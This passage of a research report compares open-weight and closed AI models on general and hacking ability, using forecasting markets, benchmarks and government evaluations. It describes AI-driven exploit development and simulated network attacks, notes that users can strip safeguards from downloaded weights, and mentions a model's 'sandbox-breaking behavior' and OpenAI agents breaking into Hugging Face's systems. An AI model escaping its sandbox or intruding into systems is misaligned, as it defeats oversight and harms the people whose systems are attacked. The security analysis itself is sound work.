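where p is the probability that the forecasters gave it. A forecast of 50% earns 0 and certainty earns 100. The score is averaged over time, and a steady forecast that earned 22 would have been 2^(0.22 − 1), or about 58%.

This is a rough average over the question's life, and early forecasts could have been lower or higher. The true average would be above 58% if Metaculus reduced the score because the question closed long before its deadline. Even so, the score suggests that forecasters were not very confident for much of the time. The deadline was more than three and a half years after GPT-4's release, and open-weight developers took less than half that long.

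In another Metaculus question, *When will an LLM replace GPT-4 at the top of the chat.lmsys.org*, NMorrison (2023) asked when GPT-4 would lose first place on Chatbot Arena. The community's forecast was 19 April 2024, 24 days after the actual date of 26 March. The forecast is undated, so its accuracy is hard to judge. It would be excellent if made when the question opened in September 2023, but much less impressive if made in March 2024, since Claude 3 Opus had been available since 4 March and voters were already comparing it with GPT-4.

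The frontier was the hardest target because it keeps moving. RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) posed the same question for several successive years in *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1*. The answer was "no" for 2024 and "yes" for 2025, and Metaculus annulled the question for 2026. The "yes" for 2025 must have allowed an open model to trail the leader by some distance, since OpenAI's o1 was still well ahead of DeepSeek-V3. A fixed target was more useful for forecasting whether open-weight models would reach GPT-4's level.

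### Manifold

Manifold is a website where people bet play money on future events, and the market price serves as a probability. One of its markets was *When will an open-source LLM be released with a better performance*. To qualify, a model had to match or beat GPT-4 on at least three general benchmarks, and its developer had to publish both the code and the weights. Traders put 88% on the second half of 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B came out. They put 2% on the first half of that year and 5% on 2025.

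Other Manifold markets had the following prices:

| Event | Price | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Open model as good as GPT-4 by June 2024 | 12% | Near tie in June, clear match in July |
| Open model matches or beats GPT-4 by the end of 2024 | 83% | Yes, on broad benchmarks |
| Open model beats GPT-4 in 2024 | 76% | Market ended without a result |
| Chinese model about as good as GPT-4 before 2025 | 89% | Yes |
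| GPT-4-level model runs on one RTX 4090 graphics card by March 2025 | 31% | Arguable |
| GPT-4-level model trained with a hundredth of the energy by 2026 | 82% | Probably yes |

The prices are undated, so these forecasts may be less impressive than they look. Traders gave less than 1% to each of the last two quarters of 2023 and almost nothing to the first half of 2024, so most of that time had probably already passed when the prices were recorded. Meta had also said in April 2024 that it was training a model with over 400 billion parameters, so a trader who bought at 83% after that needed little foresight.

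The answers to the questions in the last two rows came later. Microsoft's Phi-4 fits easily on an RTX 4090 and beats GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, but it's doubtful that such a small model really equals GPT-4. In July 2025 LG's 1.2-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 passed GPT-4 on Artificial Analysis's index. By the 6 × N × D rule, LG would have had to train it on about 29 trillion tokens to use even a hundredth of GPT-4's compute. Newer chips also use less energy per operation, so the traders seem to have been right about energy, if one accepts the index.

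#### Disputes over the rules

Several of these markets had rules that could produce a result unrelated to models' general ability. For example, Manifold's *Will an open-source LLM beat or match GPT-4* depended entirely on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges other models' answers. An open model needed a win rate within 1% of GPT-4's under any of the available judges. Traders asked which GPT-4 the rule meant and whether GPT-4o counted. One trader thought Nvidia's Nemotron had already met the target if the rule meant the original GPT-4.

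Manifold's *Will any open-source model achieve GPT-4 level performance on MMLU through 2024?* had a clearer target, GPT-4's score of 86.4%. But a trader pointed out that a 13-billion-parameter model had already reached it because its training data was obviously contaminated. Llama 3.1 405B later scored 88.6%, so a legitimate "yes" was possible by July 2024.

That market counted any model whose weights people outside the developer could get, including stolen weights and those released only for research, because its creator was concerned about misuse. But Manifold's *Will an open source model beat GPT-4 in 2024?* required public code and agreement among experts that the model was better than the November 2023 version of GPT-4. Its creator put off specifying how many benchmarks the model had to win, and traders asked what "open source" meant and whether Llama 3 would qualify. The market resolved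 as "N/A", even though Meta had released the kind of model that most people betting on these questions had in mind.

### The Google memo

The most famous prediction that open models would catch up quickly came from an internal Google document, circulated in early April 2023 by a senior engineer whom Fortune (2023) identified as Luke Sernau. In *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, Sernau argued that Google was losing its advantage to open models rather than to OpenAI. He claimed that open-source developers were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion, and that they were doing them in weeks rather than months.

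Patel and Ahmad (2023), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, published the leaked Google document on 4 May after confirming that it was real, but said they disagreed with it. Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, called it the most interesting writing about language models he had seen in a while. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also disagreed with its conclusions, though he had not read it in detail, according to *That Google memo about having “no moat” in AI was real*.

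Sernau didn't say when an open-weight model would match GPT-4, so the error in his forecast can't be measured exactly. If "weeks, not months" had applied to GPT-4's general ability, an open-weight model would have matched it by the summer of 2023. None did until more than 15 months after he wrote.

His $100 figure also left out the most expensive step, training the underlying model. Meta trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama on about a trillion tokens, which took roughly 8 × 10^22 FLOP. At the price DeepSeek later reported for V3's main run, this would cost about $125,000, so $100 can only have paid for adapting an existing model. Gudibande and colleagues then found that models cheaply adapted in this way copied ChatGPT's style but not its ability.

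Sernau's conclusion held up better than his reasoning. By the end of 2024, many organisations offered models better than the original GPT-4, and OpenAI had cut its prices heavily. But the most important challengers were large companies and well-funded laboratories that had trained expensive models of their own.

### Altman's reply to small teams

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took nearly the opposite view at an event in Delhi in June 2023. An investor asked whether a small team with about $10 million could build something substantial in AI. Altman answered that it was hopeless for such teams to compete with OpenAI in training such models, but that it was their job to try anyway.

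Cottier estimated that in 2022 about four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have copied GPT-3 with a computing budget of $10 million. GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, so the same team could not have afforded to copy it a year later, even with large savings.

Altman was therefore probably right about small teams. The $5.6 million reported for DeepSeek-V3 covers only the final training run, so it does not show that he was wrong. However, his answer was a poor guide to who would have GPT-4-level AI, because from July 2024 a small team could download such a model without training anything.

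### Forecasts based on cost

In March 2024 Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, projected in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* that by the late 2020s or early 2030s developers could train a frontier model with about 1,000 times GPT-4's compute. Counting better algorithms, this would be equivalent to about a million times GPT-4's compute.

In Scharre's projection, the difference between the two figures implies that better algorithms reduce the training compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 1,000 over five to eight years, or by a factor of 2.4 to 4 each year. At those rates, a developer could match GPT-4 with 16% of its training compute, the amount used for DeepSeek-V3, between 16 and 26 months after GPT-4's release. DeepSeek did so after 21.5 months, which is within the projected range.

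This result supports the projection, but one model is a weak test. Since DeepSeek-V3 was better than GPT-4, the cost of training a GPT-4-level model probably fell at the fast end of Scharre's range or faster. The calculation also gives the date of a cheap training run, but Meta had already made the capability available in a different way by then.

Clark had similar expectations in the spring of 2024, when the American data company Databricks released DBRX, an open-weight model. He thought AI had two frontiers, a closed and very powerful one and an open one that cost perhaps a tenth as much to reach. This fairly described the models available that spring. Four months later Meta released a model trained with more compute than GPT-4, and the gap between the two frontiers briefly narrowed to about a month.

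### The errors in months

The first three rows add GPT-3's lags to GPT-4's release date. A reader of Cottier's study could have calculated these forecasts in March 2023, though Cottier did not make them.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's lag to a finished better model (Rethink Priorities) | October 2023 | March 2024, announced | At most 5 months too early |
| GPT-3's lag to a public better model (Rethink Priorities) | October 2024 | March 2024 | 7 months too late |
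| GPT-3's lag to shared weights (Rethink Priorities) | February 2025 | July 2024 | 7 months too late |
| Google memo (Patel and Ahmad) | No date, but soon | July 2024 | Too early, perhaps by a year |
| GPT-4 loses first place on Chatbot Arena (NMorrison) | 19 April 2024 | 26 March 2024 | 1 month too late, forecast undated |
| Downloadable equal before 2025 (Metaculus) | By the end of 2024 | 23 July 2024 | 5 months inside the deadline |
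| Downloadable equal before 2027 (Metaculus) | By the end of 2026 | 23 July 2024 | 29 months inside the deadline |
| Better open model, by period (Manifold) | Second half of 2024 | July 2024 | None, price undated |
| GPT-4 level at 16% of its compute, derived from CNAS | July 2024 to May 2025 | December 2024 | 5 months too early to 4 too late |

Forecasters on the two Metaculus questions would have been wrong only to the extent that they gave the event a low probability. The deadlines were not their predictions, so the event happening 29 months before a deadline does not mean that they were wrong by 29 months.

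For downloadable models, the better-founded forecasts were, if anything, too slow. GPT-3's history is the clearest example, and the average of about 58% on the 2027 question suggests the same. The Google memo's forecast was too fast because Sernau took quick progress with small models as a sign that open developers could soon match much larger models. This evidence is thin, because most of the surviving market prices are from too late to count and GPT-3 is a single precedent from before ChatGPT brought a surge of investment.

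### Whether anyone foresaw the cause

The answers to most of the forecasting questions cannot show whether people expected Meta's decision. On Metaculus, forecasters would have answered "yes" whether they expected a leak of GPT-4's own weights, a cheap copy or a free release by a large company. The Manifold markets had the same limitation, and the creator of the MMLU market explicitly said that a stolen model would count.

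Most forecasters who explained their reasoning expected GPT-4-level AI to spread because training would get cheaper. Sernau expected volunteers to improve small models rapidly, and Scharre's figures imply that the compute needed would fall gradually. Both happened, but neither produced the first downloadable model that clearly matched GPT-4.

Pilz and colleagues came closer in November 2023 with their point about large investors publishing weights, but they did not predict who would do so or when. Cottier came closest, a year earlier, by identifying both the motive and a likely company. He did not foresee that Meta would spend more on computation than OpenAI had, or that Chinese companies would soon do most to keep open models near the frontier. He also doubted that the openness would last. He thought it more likely than not that after five years the leaders would be too far ahead to copy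 or their followers would consider publication too dangerous.

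## Whether later capabilities will spread at the same speed

Open-weight developers took 16 months to match GPT-4, but only about four to nine months to match the models that began the next two waves of progress. In the second half of 2026, most measurements put them two to seven months behind the frontier. The lag could again grow as long as it was for GPT-4 if a leading laboratory makes another unusually large advance or withholds its best model from the public. Anthropic did both in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

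### From o1 to R1

The first sign of faster catch-up came with reasoning models. DeepSeek took 4.3 or 8.5 months, depending on the test, to match OpenAI's o1-preview with R1. Even the longer interval is about half the lag for GPT-4.

Followers had more warning this time. Cloutier and colleagues note that there had been hints of reasoning in both OpenAI's published research and its hiring, and that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing work on letting models compute for longer before they answer. DeepSeek also had a strong base model, V3, and only needed to add a new kind of training, whereas Meta had needed to train a far larger model than any it had released before. According to Epoch AI, R1 rivalled o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost.

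An advance from a new way of training an existing model may therefore spread faster than one from a much larger training run. But o1-preview is only one case, and it was an early version. The full o1, released in December 2024, stayed ahead of every open-weight model on Epoch AI's index for about seven months.

### Three eras of catching up

Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis claim that the time open-weight models need to catch up halves with each era of AI. Their eras are early scaling (2022–2024), reasoning (2024–2025) and agents (2025 onwards), meaning models that carry out long tasks with software tools. They argue that no single set of benchmarks works for all three, because developers train for a popular benchmark until it no longer distinguishes between models.

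They therefore chose new benchmarks for each era. For early scaling they used school arithmetic, short programs, trivia and a harder version of MMLU. For agents they used tests of software engineering, web research, banking tasks and command-line work. They set the best result in an era to 100, scored the other models relative to it and averaged the benchmarks with equal weight. They ran most of the tests themselves, which avoids comparing scores that developers obtained for their own models under different conditions.

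They start the first era with GPT-3.5 Turbo rather than GPT-4. It scored 75.7 on their composite, compared with 39.9 for Llama 2 70B. Llama 3.1 405B closed that gap in July 2024 with a score of 86, about 17 months after OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table compares their intervals with others that are about equally defensible.

| Era | Their comparison | Months | Alternative | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
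| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo to Llama 3.1 405B | 17 | GPT-3.5 Turbo to Mixtral 8x7B, a near tie on Epoch AI's index | 9 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview to the updated R1 | 8.5 | o1-preview to the first R1 | 4.3 |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 | GPT-5.2 to GLM-5.2 | 6 |

Their preferred intervals of 17, 8.5 and 4.8 months roughly halve each time. But intervals of 9, 8.5 and 6 months would show a slow decline, and 17, 4.3 and 4.8 months would show one large drop followed by little change. They also give the six-month interval. They begin the agent era with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 because experts found it more reliable in use, although OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released 17 days later, scored higher on their tests.

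Three intervals would be weak evidence of a trend even if they were undisputed. The researchers also chose the eras, models and benchmarks after they knew the outcome, and they admit that the choice of models is subjective. They are also cautious about the scores. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 may beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their composite, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

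### Measurements since the summer of 2026

If the lag were halving, open-weight models released in late 2026 should be clearly closer to the frontier than those of 2024. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, tested this with an index from Artificial Analysis that keeps the same scale over time. For each major open-weight release he counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score:

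| Open-weight model | Weights released | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

These lags do not fall steadily. They are backward-looking, so the figure for Llama 3.1 405B leaves out the 16-month wait for GPT-4's level. They also grow between releases, and by 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

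Other general measurements give somewhat longer lags. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2, released by Z.ai of China in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released the previous December. SemiAnalysis found the same six-month lag for this pair. In December, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the best Chinese models six and a half months behind the best American ones across dozens of tests. Epoch AI's average lags are shorter, at three months in 2025 and four in 2026, but its stricter rule gives six. Tests with private questions also tend to show longer lags than public ones.

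Press accounts from the same autumn disagree even about whether the gap is shrinking or growing. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Bloomberg Businessweek report in Spanish, describes China as closing the gap rapidly and Kimi K3 as practically equal to Anthropic's most advanced model. Six weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the lag could grow to nine months. It cites a version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index on which Fable 5.2 scores 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47. On the index Raschka used, the same two models score 368 and 337. Artificial Analysis had recently changed the Intelligence Index, partly by adding tests on which Chinese models do badly, so some of the apparent decline comes from the change to the index.

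### Hacking skills

There are now several separate estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at computer hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published its first in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of models from January to September 2025.

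The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and taking programs apart to see how they work. The tasks have four levels of difficulty, ranging from those for a technically minded beginner to those for someone with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. At every level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

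The seven-month estimate comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. The main simulation has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than the weaker Sonnet 4.5. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to keep to a long plan. The networks also had no defenders.

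AISI's tests cover only hacking, and the institute warns against drawing conclusions from them about other abilities. It also warns against using them to predict how long open-weight developers will need to match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Those two closed models, from April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen.

Most of the other estimates fall in the same range. CAISI also rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 at hacking. A study summarised in Clark's newsletter, as copied by 4o4-ai, estimated that Z.ai's earlier model, GLM-5, was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. In October Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on its hacking index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. These teams tested overlapping sets of models with different tasks, so their agreement is stronger evidence than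 another benchmark average would be.

A model that lags by only months can still score much lower. The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but scored far below the leading American models, which averaged 76.2%, The Decoder reports. The gap was smaller in a November test by the company Vals. According to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, an open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks in two simulated corporate networks, against 81% for OpenAI's best hacking model, which only approved partners can use.

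### What could shorten the lag

Training keeps getting more efficient, by a factor of perhaps three to nine a year for models at GPT-4's level. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Kimi K2.5's index score of 148.2 is slightly above the 147.4 of xAI's Grok 4, which came out six and a half months earlier and took an estimated 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP, about 86 times as much. But Grok 4 used an unusually large amount of compute for its score. GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, scored 150.0 with about an eighth of the compute. The compute estimates for both Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

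Pilz and colleagues stress that efficiency gains also benefit the leaders, so they do not shorten the lag by themselves. Followers narrow the gap only if they learn of the improvements quickly or if the leaders run short of ways to use their advantage.

AI systems can now do some of the work of AI research, and followers can use them too. A small laboratory with a good coding model needs fewer engineers to prepare data or repair a failed training run. But leaders get better models for this work months before anyone else. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, lists recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, among the ways Americans hope to widen their lead over China. AI-assisted research could therefore lengthen the lag as easily as shorten it.

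More companies, including Amazon, now publish strong weights, so a long wait is less likely if one of them stops. The lag depends only on the best open-weight model, however, and Amazon's Ergo was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro by Raschka's measure. Ergo therefore affects the lag mainly as a fallback in case the developers of stronger models stop publishing. If every Chinese developer had stopped before November, the best American weights would still have kept the lag to six months by that measure.

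The leaders might also slow down. According to El Financiero, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all supported some kind of slowdown, but neither the US nor the Chinese government seems willing to follow. If American companies paused and others continued, the lag would shrink even if the followers' methods did not improve. In a passage Qian quotes, Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for keeping the democracies' lead as large as possible so that they have room to slow down.

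### What could lengthen it

Larger training runs are the most obvious reason followers might fall further behind. The United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China, according to 80,000 Hours. Yet Chinese models are only about six months behind, and some of their recent progress did not require a new large training run. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from later training. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* attributes this simply to the skill of Z.ai, which has worked on this line of models since 2021.

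Training later models also requires chips, which may be getting harder to obtain. Tom's Hardware relays reports that the US government has tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies from data centres elsewhere in Asia, and that Z.ai has postponed releases as a result. Chinese chips are only a partial substitute. By the same account, Huawei's upcoming processor can do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, against 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. The article gives a lag of nine months but does not show how it arrives at that figure, which is best read as a warning.

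Another obstacle is that the leading laboratories no longer give everyone full access to their best models. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), anyone can use Fable 5.2, but its safeguards redirect high-risk hacking requests to an older model. Organisations must apply for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions. OpenAI took a similar approach that month, releasing GPT-6 Cyber first to a limited number of customers, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

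Such restrictions make it harder to train a follower on the most dangerous skills. They also make the lag look shorter than it is, because most indices compare open-weight models with the closed models that the public can use. But a follower can still learn general programming from the public version, and much of hacking is programming. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 mainly to write better code and says that the model's skill at finding flaws grew unexpectedly fast.

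Defences against distillation could matter more widely, since they cover ordinary requests too. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic described stronger defences in October and that such measures are affecting DeepSeek. How much these defences slow followers depends on how much followers still rely on distillation, which is disputed. Lambert, who expects that reliance to fall, predicted in February 2026 that open-weight models would most likely stay six to nine months behind.

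Open-weight developers can stop releasing their models' weights. Meta, which released the first clear open-weight match for GPT-4, offered its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, only as a service. Alibaba did the same with Qwen 4. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it delayed the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this short delay with OpenAI's and Anthropic's lasting registration requirements.

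So far, when one leading publisher of strong open weights has fallen behind, another developer has always replaced it. Alibaba and DeepSeek replaced Meta, and Moonshot and Z.ai have since overtaken Alibaba and DeepSeek. A state that plans to download a model needs only one company to publish it, so the lag would become much longer only if several companies stopped publishing at about the same time, for example because their governments required it or because free weights no longer helped their business.

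### A projection from Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is a suitable test because Anthropic first showed it as a restricted model, on 7 April 2026, and because its hacking ability is a fairly definite target. The projection below starts on that date. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training the model in mid-February, so its technical lead would be almost two months longer if counted from then.

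Public access came quickly, with a low value of half a month and a high value of two months. The low value is based on GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. The high value is based on Anthropic's public release of Fable 5. Both models came with safeguards. The delay before unrestricted public access can't be measured yet, since Anthropic still required applications for Mythos 5.2 seven months after the first announcement.

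The date for open weights is disputed. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, writes that GLM-5.3 crossed Mythos Preview's threshold "by all measures". Z.ai planned to release those weights around 28 August, which gives a low value of 4.7 months. Epoch AI's hacking index contradicts this claim. It puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the leading models, which corresponds to January or February, when no one outside Anthropic had access to Mythos Preview. 80,000 Hours also wrote in December that China was expected to have an equally good model within months, which implies that it did not have one yet.

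The high estimate for open-weight models, 14 months, comes from a calculation. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) compiles the public evidence on Mythos Preview. According to a summary of it on jc-aiwiki, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits. If open-weight models follow that trend seven months behind, they will need 7 + 7 = 14 months to match Mythos Preview. This assumes that a follower cannot copy a jump faster than ordinary progress would bring it to the same point. DeepSeek did copy o1's jump faster, so 14 months may be too long.

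No state far from the frontier has yet announced a model of this kind, so the projection's remaining steps are based on what happened with GPT-4-level models. A state that only downloads the weights could run them almost at once. Yandex offered OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in Russia one day after its release. For a slow case, the projection adds eight months, the time between the release of Llama 3.1 405B and the unveiling of Iran's national platform. Outsiders don't know which models that platform ran, however. Lambert expects states to use open models to gain a first foothold in AI of their own, but he gives no dates.

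The projection for independent training is based on Sber, the Russian bank. If its own tests are right, Sber may have trained a GPT-4-level model eight months after Llama 3.1 405B. It published clearly competitive scores after 24 months. The last row adds these delays to the open-weight dates.

| Stage | Low, months | High, months | Dates | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release with safeguards | 0.5 | 2 | April to June 2026 | Known dates, approximate match |
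| Open weights | 4.7 | 14 | August 2026 to June 2027 | Low value disputed, high value calculated |
| Use by a state that only downloads | 4.7 | 22 | August 2026 to February 2028 | Guess from Russia and Iran |
| Independent training in such a state | 13 | 38 | May 2027 to June 2029 | Guess from Russia alone |

The estimates in the last row are the weakest. Russia has a large bank with an experienced AI team, while neither Iran nor North Korea is known to have trained even a GPT-4-level model more than three years after GPT-4's release. For them the high value has no upper limit. The low value for downloading assumes that somebody in the state has a large enough server and uses the model secretly, which outsiders might not learn about for years.

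### Two readings of the same delay

One view is that states far from the frontier will remain marginal however short the download lag becomes. They get only what foreign companies decide to publish, in the form those companies choose, and they cannot commission the next version. Russia, Iran and North Korea depend on Chinese models, and even the best of these have trailed the best American models in repeated evaluations. Qian argues that fear of a Chinese lead owes more to selective evidence than to measured ability.

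The frontier is also still advancing, and Epoch AI finds that it has gained about 14 points a year on the Epoch index since September 2024. At that rate, it would be 15 points higher by the earliest date in the last row of the projection and 44 points higher by the latest. By comparison, the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was about eight points. A state that trained its own version of Mythos Preview would be using it against opponents who had far better models and had already had years to find and fix the same flaws.

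Some early evidence supports this view. In early October, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert saw little public sign that much had changed. He thought that even an accidental release of Mythos in April would have sped up existing trouble without changing its nature. Defenders can also download open-weight models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

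The opposing view is that the risk depends on whether a model can defeat a particular target, however far it trails the best models. A model that can break into a hospital's old server can do so whether it arrives in 2026 or 2028, even if a leading laboratory has a model two generations better by then, unless somebody has repaired the server in the meantime. The same holds for any ability with a fixed threshold, such as helping to make a particular weapon. Rank among AI powers and dependence on others then matter little, because one published copy of a capable model is enough. AISI notes that a developer cannot withdraw downloaded weights, and that users can remove the model's safeguards.

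Epoch AI gave an example in October 2026. When Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, fixes a security flaw, the fix appears in Firefox's public code before users receive the update. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn these fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. In one of them, as Lambert quotes, an attacker could copy files from a user's computer once the user visited a website. Mozilla works closely with Anthropic and has had access to better models than GLM-5.3, but that did not help users who were still waiting for the update.

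Shortly before Epoch AI published its report, a wave of serious flaws in widely used software became public, including some in the programming platform GitLab. Lambert largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it, and he conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for what was coming. Most of what he describes is people finding flaws, which defenders also do to make progress, so the episode is not yet evidence for either view.

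The two views differ first over whether better defences can neutralise an older capability. In software they often can, because a repaired flaw stays repaired. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may favour attackers so heavily that even a defender with a superior model could not stop an attacker with a weaker one. For such a capability, later progress at the frontier would offer little protection, so the most important date is when an open-weight model first matches it.

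Where defence does work, it has to be finished in time. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have the closed models, and for Mythos Preview's abilities it was between 4.7 and 14 months. Some repairs can easily be prepared in that time. OpenAI prepared patches for 948 potential problems in the Linux kernel, the core of most servers' software, for $1.2 million, according to TechCrunch figures cited by The Vanguard USA. Installing repairs everywhere takes longer. A critic of open weights quoted by The Next Web points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Some security researchers also complain that restrictions on OpenAI's models leave them worse equipped than attackers with unrestricted open-weight ones.

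It also matters whether such a state lacks what the model provides. Finding a flaw is only one step of an attack, and someone still has to deliver the exploit, move through the network and profit from the result. North Korea's hackers stole billions before they had much help from AI, so a better model may speed up their attacks more than it widens the range of attacks they can carry out. For a government without such people, a model that can carry out most of a 32-step attack could make a real difference, and the cost would hardly deter it. AISI estimates that one full attempt at its simulated network costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though neither model completed the attack. If an open-weight model does complete it, that result and a later count of the real attacks that depended on the model would show how much the months of delay matter better than any index could.
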